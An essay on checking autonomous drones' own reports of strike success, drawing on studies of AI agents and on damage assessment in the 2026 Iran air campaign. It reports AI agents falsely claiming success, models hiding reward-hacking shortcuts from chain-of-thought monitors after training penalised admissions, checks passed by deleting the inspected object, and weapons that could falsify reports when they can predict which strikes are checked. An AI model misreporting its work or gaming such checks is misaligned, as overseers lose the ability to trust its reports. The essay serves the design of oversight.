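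One result suggests that an independent check may discourage false claims as well as catch them. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied AI agents in simulated customer service. In airline and retail tasks, 45 to 47 percent of failures ended with a false claim of success. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, the figure was 3 percent. But only the telecom tasks had such a customer, and they differed in other ways too, so Advani does not treat the check as the proven cause.

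An outside judge helps only if it can observe the result. Advani had five language models judge the agents' transcripts, and none separated false successes from real ones well, even with the full task description. Confident closing language misled them. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) found that when a judge could not see the relevant evidence, it accepted 40 percent of the changes that had made the work worse. This failure disappeared on a task where the finished work showed whether it met the requirements. The agent's verdict on its own work was uninformative in both cases. An analyst who reads an independent summary of the drone's mission is in the same position as the judge that could not see the evidence. Examining a clear picture of the turbines is closer to judging the finished work.

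A bad test can also mislead an independent observer. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, built checks that the working agent could not alter and removed the agent's own claim from the decision. They then found 47 checks that an agent could pass by deleting the thing being inspected, all in code that had already passed review. Similarly, a battlefield rule might count a radar as destroyed when it no longer appears in the picture. A drone could satisfy that rule without damaging the radar, by flying low enough to make the crew drive it away.

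After Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired the checks, none of 209 deliberately ruined pieces of work passed, but 23.3 percent passed when they tried new kinds of damage. A perfect record against familiar tricks is therefore weak evidence that the checks will catch unfamiliar ones, so a headquarters that tests its assessors with fake strikes should keep devising different kinds.

Most of these agents worked on text and code, and the drone's software may be built quite differently, so the percentages don't apply to weapons. Still, they make it unreasonable to assume that a system reports its own work accurately unless something has made it lie.

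### What happens when training penalises an admission

A mistake at Google shows how training can make a self-report less informative. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning sometimes mentions a shortcut, such as passing a test without doing the task. *CoT Monitoring*, an earlier OpenAI paper, found that reading a model's reasoning can catch such shortcuts, known as reward hacking, far better than watching only its actions and outputs.

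*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. Terms related to shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent, but the share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent during training. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, every 100 at the start would have become 126 by the end, with unmentioned shortcuts rising from 11 to 46 and mentioned ones falling from 89 to 80. Someone who counted only admissions would have seen a 10 percent improvement,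 and someone who counted only the terms would have seen a 61 percent improvement, although the number of shortcuts had grown by about a quarter.

In a comparable run where the scoring could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate. This supports blocking the scoring's access to the reasoning, because the admissions continued when they could not affect the reward. This is one small comparison on a language model, but the mechanism doesn't depend on language. If developers penalise a drone whenever its log records "impact not observed", training may reduce these entries without improving the drone's view of the impact.

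Developers should therefore score the strike from outside evidence, and neither reward nor penalise the drone for what it reports. They should also keep one outside source out of the reward. Suppose satellite images decide the reward, and a ground team inspects a random sample of targets but its findings are not used in training. If the success rate measured from satellite images rises from 50 to 72 percent while the rate measured by the ground team stays at 60, the drone has probably learned to produce scenes that look like successful strikes in satellite images.

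Uesato and colleagues suggest using a tampering detector in a similar way, to decide whether to release a system rather than to train it. The protection weakens with repeated use. If developers reject a version because of the ground team's findings, train another, and repeat until one passes, they are selecting for drones that satisfy the ground team and may end up with one that fools it too.

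## What outside evidence costs and how to ration it

A headquarters cannot check every strike with an outside source, because each check takes time, occupies a sensor that could be finding new targets, and needs an analyst to interpret the result. In a fast campaign many strikes will go unchecked, so staff have to choose which to check.

### Why assessment falls behind the bombing

In the 1991 Gulf War, American assessors covered only 41 percent of the strategic targets that GAO later analysed. GAO repeated that figure in a 2004 review of more recent campaigns, and noted that crews may have bombed some targets again unnecessarily. An earlier GAO report listed the failure to collect and distribute timely damage assessments among the limits on air power in 1991. The Pentagon's *Joint Battle Damage Assessment (JBDA)*, a summary of a five-year test programme, reports that commanders in that war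 needed more assessments than intelligence collection could support, and that there were too few trained analysts.

Both problems returned in Iraq in 2003, when assessments again could not keep up with operations. Central Command normally had three to five people working full-time on battle-damage assessment. It raised that number to about 60, still a fraction of its estimated need, and many of the newcomers had to learn on the job. In Afghanistan the command had received mission reports in at least 23 formats, so staff spent time re-entering data by hand.

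Guided weapons have made it harder to observe the results of a strike. A crew can release a satellite-guided bomb miles from its target and go on to the next one, so nobody may be watching when it lands. The bomb also works through cloud that would hide the result from an ordinary camera.

Slow assessment also causes problems. GAO warned that ground troops who don't know what survived an air attack advance more slowly and may have to get close to the enemy to find out. In 2003, commanders planned to judge how their attacks were changing the Iraqi system as a whole, but operations moved faster than their analysis, and they went back to counting destroyed targets.

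The test programme developed improvements, including a short training course on disc. In 2004 GAO found that commands could choose whether to adopt them and that many of the improvements had not spread beyond Korea. But according to the programme's own summary, four major commands were using them.

The delay varies widely between phases of the assessment, and GAO's 2004 review does not give it in hours. An analyst can assess a collapsed roof as soon as a clear picture arrives. According to Just Security, it often takes weeks to confirm that the bomb hit the right building or to assess damage underground. An assessment of the whole target system has to wait for many such findings.

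Much of the delay can come from waiting in a queue. Say a campaign strikes 400 targets a day and outside sources can assess 120. The backlog grows by 280 a day and reaches 2,800 after ten days. If staff work through it in order, a target struck on the eleventh day will wait

2,800 / 120 = 23 days,

even if the assessment itself takes an hour. Unless capacity rises to 400 a day, the headquarters will never assess some strikes in time to matter. It should decide which ones to skip, because a first-come queue would delay the most important strikes as much as the least important.

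### How much of the 2026 campaign anyone checked

In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets and Israel struck over 750 more, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*. The American pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after the tenth day. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, later gave the total as 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. US Central Command's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet*, published on 6 April 2026, also lists more than 13,000 "targets struck".

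In 2022, 20 people in an Army corps using the Maven software system did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. That comparison does not cover damage assessment. If software helped assessors less than it helped target planners, the backlog of unassessed strikes will have grown faster than in earlier wars.

There appears to be no public count of how many of the 13,000 strikes analysts assessed. Two days into the war, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that damage assessment would "take some time", according to the defence publisher Janes.

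The nearest public measure dates from late March, after almost a month of bombing, when American forces had hit more than 10,000 targets. *U.S. can only confirm about a third of Iran's missile arsenal destroyed* (Stewart, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports, citing five people familiar with the intelligence, that the United States was certain it had destroyed about a third of Iran's missiles. Bombing had probably damaged, destroyed or buried another third. These are shares of missiles, so they don't show what proportion of strikes analysts had assessed. Estimates of the prewar stock ran from 2,500 to about 6,000 missiles, so a third could mean anywhere from about 830 to 2,000.

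Results were easier to establish for ships than for missiles, because a large ship is usually in the open and a missile may be in a tunnel. Central Command said it had sunk 92 percent of Iran's large naval vessels but declined to say precisely how much of the missile force it had destroyed. An overall figure for the share of strikes assessed could therefore look good even if assessors knew little about the targets that worried commanders most.

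The Washington Times (2026) reported that the United States had no troops on the ground in Iran to confirm the damage, and relied on satellites and drones such as the MQ-9 Reaper, which can circle a building and view it from several angles. Israeli satellites photographed Iran more than 50,000 times during the war, or well over 1,000 times a day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel took 50,000 satellite photos of Iran in Operation Roaring Lion*. Israel presumably took many of these pictures to find targets rather than to check strikes, and someone has to compare a picture with an earlier one to assess the damage.

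Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, thinks the main risk of military AI depends less on whether a person or a machine decides than on "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". He told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that a military can't tell whether its AI tools are making things better or worse if it doesn't assess the effects. Steven Feldstein, another former official, criticised the attention paid to the number of targets the military had struck. Commanders fell back on much the same kind of count in 2003.

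### What limits coverage

Drones can assess damage only where they can survive. By late March the United States had local air superiority over large parts of Iran, but analysts told The Washington Times that other areas were still "highly contested". Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel, said good assessment from the air takes air superiority and "a willingness to lose some drones". Iran reportedly destroyed some 24 Reapers, according to C4ISRNET's *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*. Some of them may not have been assessing damage, so the figure shows how dangerous the airspace was but not how many drones were lost doing assessments.

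Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9s Over Iran* describes the same drones finding and striking targets, and FPRI's *The UAV Enabled Anti Air Defense Campaign in the Third Gulf War* (2026) adds that they monitored air defences and sometimes passed data to other shooters. Time spent over an old target therefore left them less time to look for new ones.

That loss can be smaller than it seems. Suppose a drone spends half an hour assessing each of 20 struck targets, ten hours in all. If it would have found one new target for every five hours of searching, it misses two new targets. But if 30 percent of the strikes failed, it will find about six targets that survived, and staff already know what and where they are. For fixed targets, checking old strikes may be the quicker way to find something worth attacking. The advantage is smaller for mobile targets, which may have left.

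More flights help less with underground sites. Some of Iran's nuclear facilities lie under hundreds of feet of rock, and the head of the IAEA said that only returning inspectors could determine how badly the attacks had damaged the equipment. A senior American official told Stewart and colleagues that there might never be an accurate number for Iran's missiles. Once a satellite image shows a collapsed tunnel entrance, another picture the same day adds little. The headquarters would do better to watch for digging or for launches from the area.

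Attacks on communications can also destroy a source of evidence. The Washington Examiner's *How US intelligence is guiding the Iran war effort* explains that the Pentagon makes a classified "gain-loss" assessment before attacking Iranian communications, because American agencies may be listening to them. If a strike disables the network on which air-defence crews report their losses, analysts will know less about every other strike on those crews.

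Assessments also go out of date, because damaged sites can be repaired. *Construction Of Iran's "Eagle 44" Underground Airbase Hasn't Stopped Despite War* (Ellis-Jones, 2026) reports that satellite images in October 2026 showed new construction and cleared wreckage at a bombed Iranian airbase with underground hangars. Rechecking 900 repairable sites once a month takes 30 observations a day. A headquarters with 120 observations a day would use a quarter of them on rechecks before assessing any new strikes.

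### How far software can help

Automatic damage detection could shorten the queue when analysts, rather than cameras, are in short supply. There is little public evidence of how well it worked in Iran. *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026) reported in April that Stanley said his office was testing its algorithms diligently, but that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often, if at all, Maven's software mistook an intact building for a ruin. The Washington Examiner says that combining satellite images with intercepts can produce detailed assessments quickly, but adds that this is "the concept".

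Staff need two error rates, one for destroyed targets and one for intact ones, preferably for each type of target. A single accuracy figure can mislead. If 70 percent of strikes succeed, a program that labels every target "destroyed" is 70 percent accurate but useless, because it never identifies a failed strike.

With invented rates, suppose the software correctly labels 90 percent of destroyed targets and 90 percent of intact ones. Of 400 struck targets, 280 are destroyed and 120 intact. The software labels 252 of the destroyed targets and 12 of the intact ones "destroyed", so that label is right

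252 / (252 + 12) = 95 percent

of the time, just enough for CONFIRMED. Now give the same software images of 100 hardened targets, of which bombing destroyed only 30. It labels 27 of those and 7 intact ones "destroyed", and the label is right only 79 percent of the time. The software is no worse at reading pictures. Its "destroyed" label is less reliable because more of the targets survived.

Software with these error rates could still help staff prioritize the queue. In the first example, it labels 136 targets "intact", and analysts should check those before the other 264 because a surviving target requires a decision. They should also check a random sample of the 264, because the 12 survivors among them would otherwise go unnoticed.

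### Choosing which strikes to check

The value of a check depends on how likely the current assessment is to be wrong and how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that a fuel lorry survived, and its survival would do the attacker 1 unit of harm. There is only a 5 percent chance that a radar on the route of crewed bombers survived, but its survival would do 200 units of harm. The expected harm is 0.4 units for the lorry and 10 for the radar. The radar should therefore get the check, even though its assessment already qualifies as CONFIRMED and the lorry's does not.

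Staff can't do this sum for 400 strikes a day, but they can sort targets into groups beforehand. The numbers below are for an invented day on which outside sources can observe 120 of 400 strikes:

| Group | Status until outside evidence arrives | What settles it | Strikes | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-consequence targets | Open | Outside evidence only | 60 | 60 |
| Targets that matter for the next few days | Provisional, with a deadline | Outside evidence, or a decision at the deadline | 140 | Random |
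| Lesser targets attacked with a weapon of known reliability | Estimated | The estimate, labeled as one | 200 | Random |

The random checks cover 60 of the 340 strikes in the last two groups.

High-consequence targets include a nerve-agent store, a radar on the bombers' route, and a power station if a ground attack depends on a blackout. Staff keep such a target on the active list until an outside source has established the result, however good the weapon's video looks.

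A provisional result needs a deadline because staff tend to forget that it is provisional once it is in a database. An entry might read "turbines destroyed, provisional until Thursday 18:00". If no outside evidence has arrived by then, the entry should return to "unknown" unless a named officer extends it and gives a reason.

The deadline doesn't have to slow the campaign. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that the American system for planning daily air attacks needs 72 hours of lead time, so planners can schedule a second attack on the power station immediately and cancel it if a satellite image 48 hours later shows wrecked turbines. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want AI to shorten the planning cycle, which would make aircraft more responsive but leave less time for such evidence to arrive.

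For the lesser targets, staff can use an estimated damage assessment. Some Pentagon officials made a similar case to GAO in 2004, arguing that leaders relied too heavily on pictures and sometimes delayed operations until they had full visual confirmation, even though weapons had become reliable enough for some results to be predicted. Those officials were talking about guided bombs aimed by people. An autonomous drone's success rate also depends on which targets it chooses, so a rate measured on parked lorries may be far too high for moving ones.

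The headquarters should assign strikes to groups using its own target list. If staff rely on the weapon's description of the target instead, a radar van reported as a lorry will put the strike in a group with fewer checks. Where the weapon finds its own targets, staff may have no other description, which is a good reason to check more of those strikes.

### Targets that escape while staff wait

The main objection to waiting for outside evidence is that the target may leave. A missile launcher that survives the first bomb may be gone before an outside drone arrives to check. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran, including 4,000 "dynamic" targets that they engaged in real time, according to Shafaq News' *US hits 13K+ targets Epic Fury operation against Iran* (2026).

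Suppose bombs destroy 70 of 100 launchers, and a second bomb would have the same 70 percent chance of destroying a survivor. If the commander bombs all 100 sites again immediately, those 100 bombs destroy 21 of the 30 survivors. If the commander waits half an hour for an outside check, half of the survivors drive away. Crews then bomb only the 15 that remain and destroy 10 or 11. Waiting saves 85 bombs but leaves about ten more launchers intact. A commander whose cities are under missile attack would probably accept using the extra bombs, at least where no civilians live nearby.

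A launcher may escape while a commander waits for outside evidence, so the commander can order a second bomb, or send the aircraft elsewhere, based on the drone's own video. Training can wait for weeks, so the developers can leave the result of the first strike blank, and withhold any reward from the weapon, until someone has checked it. If no evidence ever arrives, they can leave the strike out of the training data, provided the weapon had no influence over which strikes went unchecked.

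Separating action from reward doesn't protect people who have to act on a false report. If a crewed bomber flies past a radar because a drone wrongly reported it destroyed, the crew is in danger however the developers score the drone. The radar therefore belongs in the high-consequence group. The commander should wait for outside evidence, choose another route or plan the flight as if the radar were still working.

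### What random checks can find

On the invented day, outside sources check 60 strikes chosen at random from the 340 in the last two groups. Suppose 5 percent of the weapon's reports are false. The chance that the sample includes at least one false report is

1 − 0.95^60 = 95 percent.

An outside source will miss some of them. If each check detects 80 percent of false reports, the chance that a given check finds one falls from 5 to 4 percent, and the chance of catching at least one is

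1 − 0.96^60 = 91 percent.

(Both chances are slightly higher in practice, because staff would not draw the same strike twice.)

About 17 of the 340 reports are false, and the random checks will catch two or three of them, leaving the other 14 or 15 in the database. The checks help staff judge how far to trust the weapon's reports in general, but they are unlikely to catch a false report about any particular target.

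An outside source can also wrongly contradict true reports. If it does so 5 percent of the time, it will contradict about three of 57 true reports, slightly more than the number of false reports it catches. Staff who punished a unit or retrained a drone after every contradiction would be wrong more than half the time. Before doing either, they should check the five or so contradicted targets again with a different kind of sensor.

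A day without a confirmed false report isn't strong evidence that the weapon is reliable. Even if 6 percent of its reports were false, there would be about a 5 percent chance of catching none in 60 checks. If staff still had no confirmed false reports after ten such days, or 600 checks, they could be about 95 percent confident that the rate was below about 0.6 percent. This assumes that the weapon's software did not change during the ten days, so staff should restart the count after each update.

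The alternative is to distrust every unobserved strike and attack all 280 targets again. If 70 percent of the first strikes succeeded, this spends

0.70 × 280 = 196

weapons on targets that were already destroyed. CSIS puts the price of a common guided bomb at less than $100,000 and that of a long-range missile at about $3.5 million. The waste would be up to about $20 million with the bombs and $686 million with the missiles, for one day's strikes. It would also endanger people near 196 targets for no military gain. For comparison, the Pentagon estimated that it had used $22.3 billion worth of munitions in the Iran war by 29 June, according to the Lead Inspector General (2026).

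Random checks can avoid most of this waste by showing that the weapon's reports are good enough to use. If the weapon misreports 5 percent of surviving targets and 5 percent of destroyed ones, it will report failure for about 80 of the 84 survivors and about 10 of the 196 destroyed targets. Attacking those 90 again wastes only about 10 weapons and leaves about four survivors without a second attack.

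The same figures can be used to set a price limit for a single check. If staff would otherwise attack every unobserved target again, a reliable check saves 0.7 of a weapon on average. It is worth buying if it costs less than 70 percent of the second strike, or about $2.5 million when that strike would use a $3.5 million missile. When the weapon is a cheap bomb, the danger to crews and civilians may be a better reason to check before striking again than the money saved.

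### How large a penalty has to be

Random checks can also discourage false reports if a weapon or unit loses more when caught than it gains when it isn't. Suppose a false report earns 1 point if nobody detects it, and staff detect 20 percent of false reports. Out of 100 false reports, 80 earn a point each and 20 incur the penalty. False reporting loses points overall only if

20 × penalty > 80 × 1,

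so the penalty must exceed 4 points. In general, if *q* is the chance of detection, the penalty must be more than (1 − *q*) / *q* times the gain. This assumes that a unit caught making a false report also forfeits the point. If it keeps the point, the penalty has to exceed five times the gain.

The chance of detection is lower than the share of strikes that staff check. On the invented day, they check 60 of 340 strikes, or 18 percent, and detect 80 percent of the false reports among them. The chance of detection is therefore 14 percent, so the penalty must exceed about six times the gain. To raise the chance to 20 percent, they would have to check 85 strikes.

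Such a penalty suits a military unit or a manufacturer whose pay depends on reported strikes. It changes a weapon's software only if developers include it in the training score or use it to choose between versions. Even then it is crude, because it punishes an honest mistake as heavily as a fake, and training could make the drone report less.

For software, developers can instead remove the gain by basing the whole reward on the random checks and never on the weapon's reports. With 60 checks among 340 strikes, each target that the outside source finds destroyed earns about 5.7 points (340 / 60), and unchecked strikes earn nothing. If the checks are accurate, the average reward matches the true success rate. A distant strike then has the same chance of credit as a near one, but only if outside sources can observe the distant targets selected for checks. In Ukraine's programme, by contrast,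 missions too deep to film earned no points.

### Why the weapon must not predict the checks

Both methods fail if the weapon can tell which strikes staff will check. It could then report accurately on those strikes and falsely on the rest. Under the method that relies on penalties, the chance of detecting a false report would be zero, so no penalty would be large enough to deter one. Under the other method, hitting the turbines would earn the drone points only when a check was coming.

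A penalty can also fail when the drone can only partly predict whether a false report will be detected. Suppose half of the strikes take place in clear weather, where staff detect 35 percent of false reports, and half under cloud, where they detect 5 percent. The average is still 20 percent, and a penalty of five times the gain would be enough if that rate applied to every strike. But the penalty has to exceed only 1.9 times the gain in clear weather and 19 times under cloud, so the drone still benefits on average from false reports under cloud. Its camera shows whether there is cloud, so it could learn this difference in training.

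Staff should therefore choose the sample at random after the weapon files its report, and keep the list off any network the weapon can read. Some evidence has to come from sensors that observe the strike as it happens, and a reconnaissance drone overhead may reveal that the strike will be checked. Staff can also send drones over some strikes they don't intend to check, or use satellites that pass over checked and unchecked targets alike. If cloud hides a selected target, they should keep it in the sample and try again with radar or on another day. Replacing it with a target under clear skies would again make strikes in clear weather more likely to be checked than strikes under cloud.

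Staff can compare reported success rates to see whether the secret of which strikes will be checked has leaked. Since they choose the 60 checked strikes at random, the weapon should report success about as often on them as on the 280 unchecked ones. If it reports success on 72 percent of the checked strikes and 90 percent of the others, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Staff should then look for anything that differed between the two groups before the weapon filed its reports, such as the time of day or an aircraft overhead.
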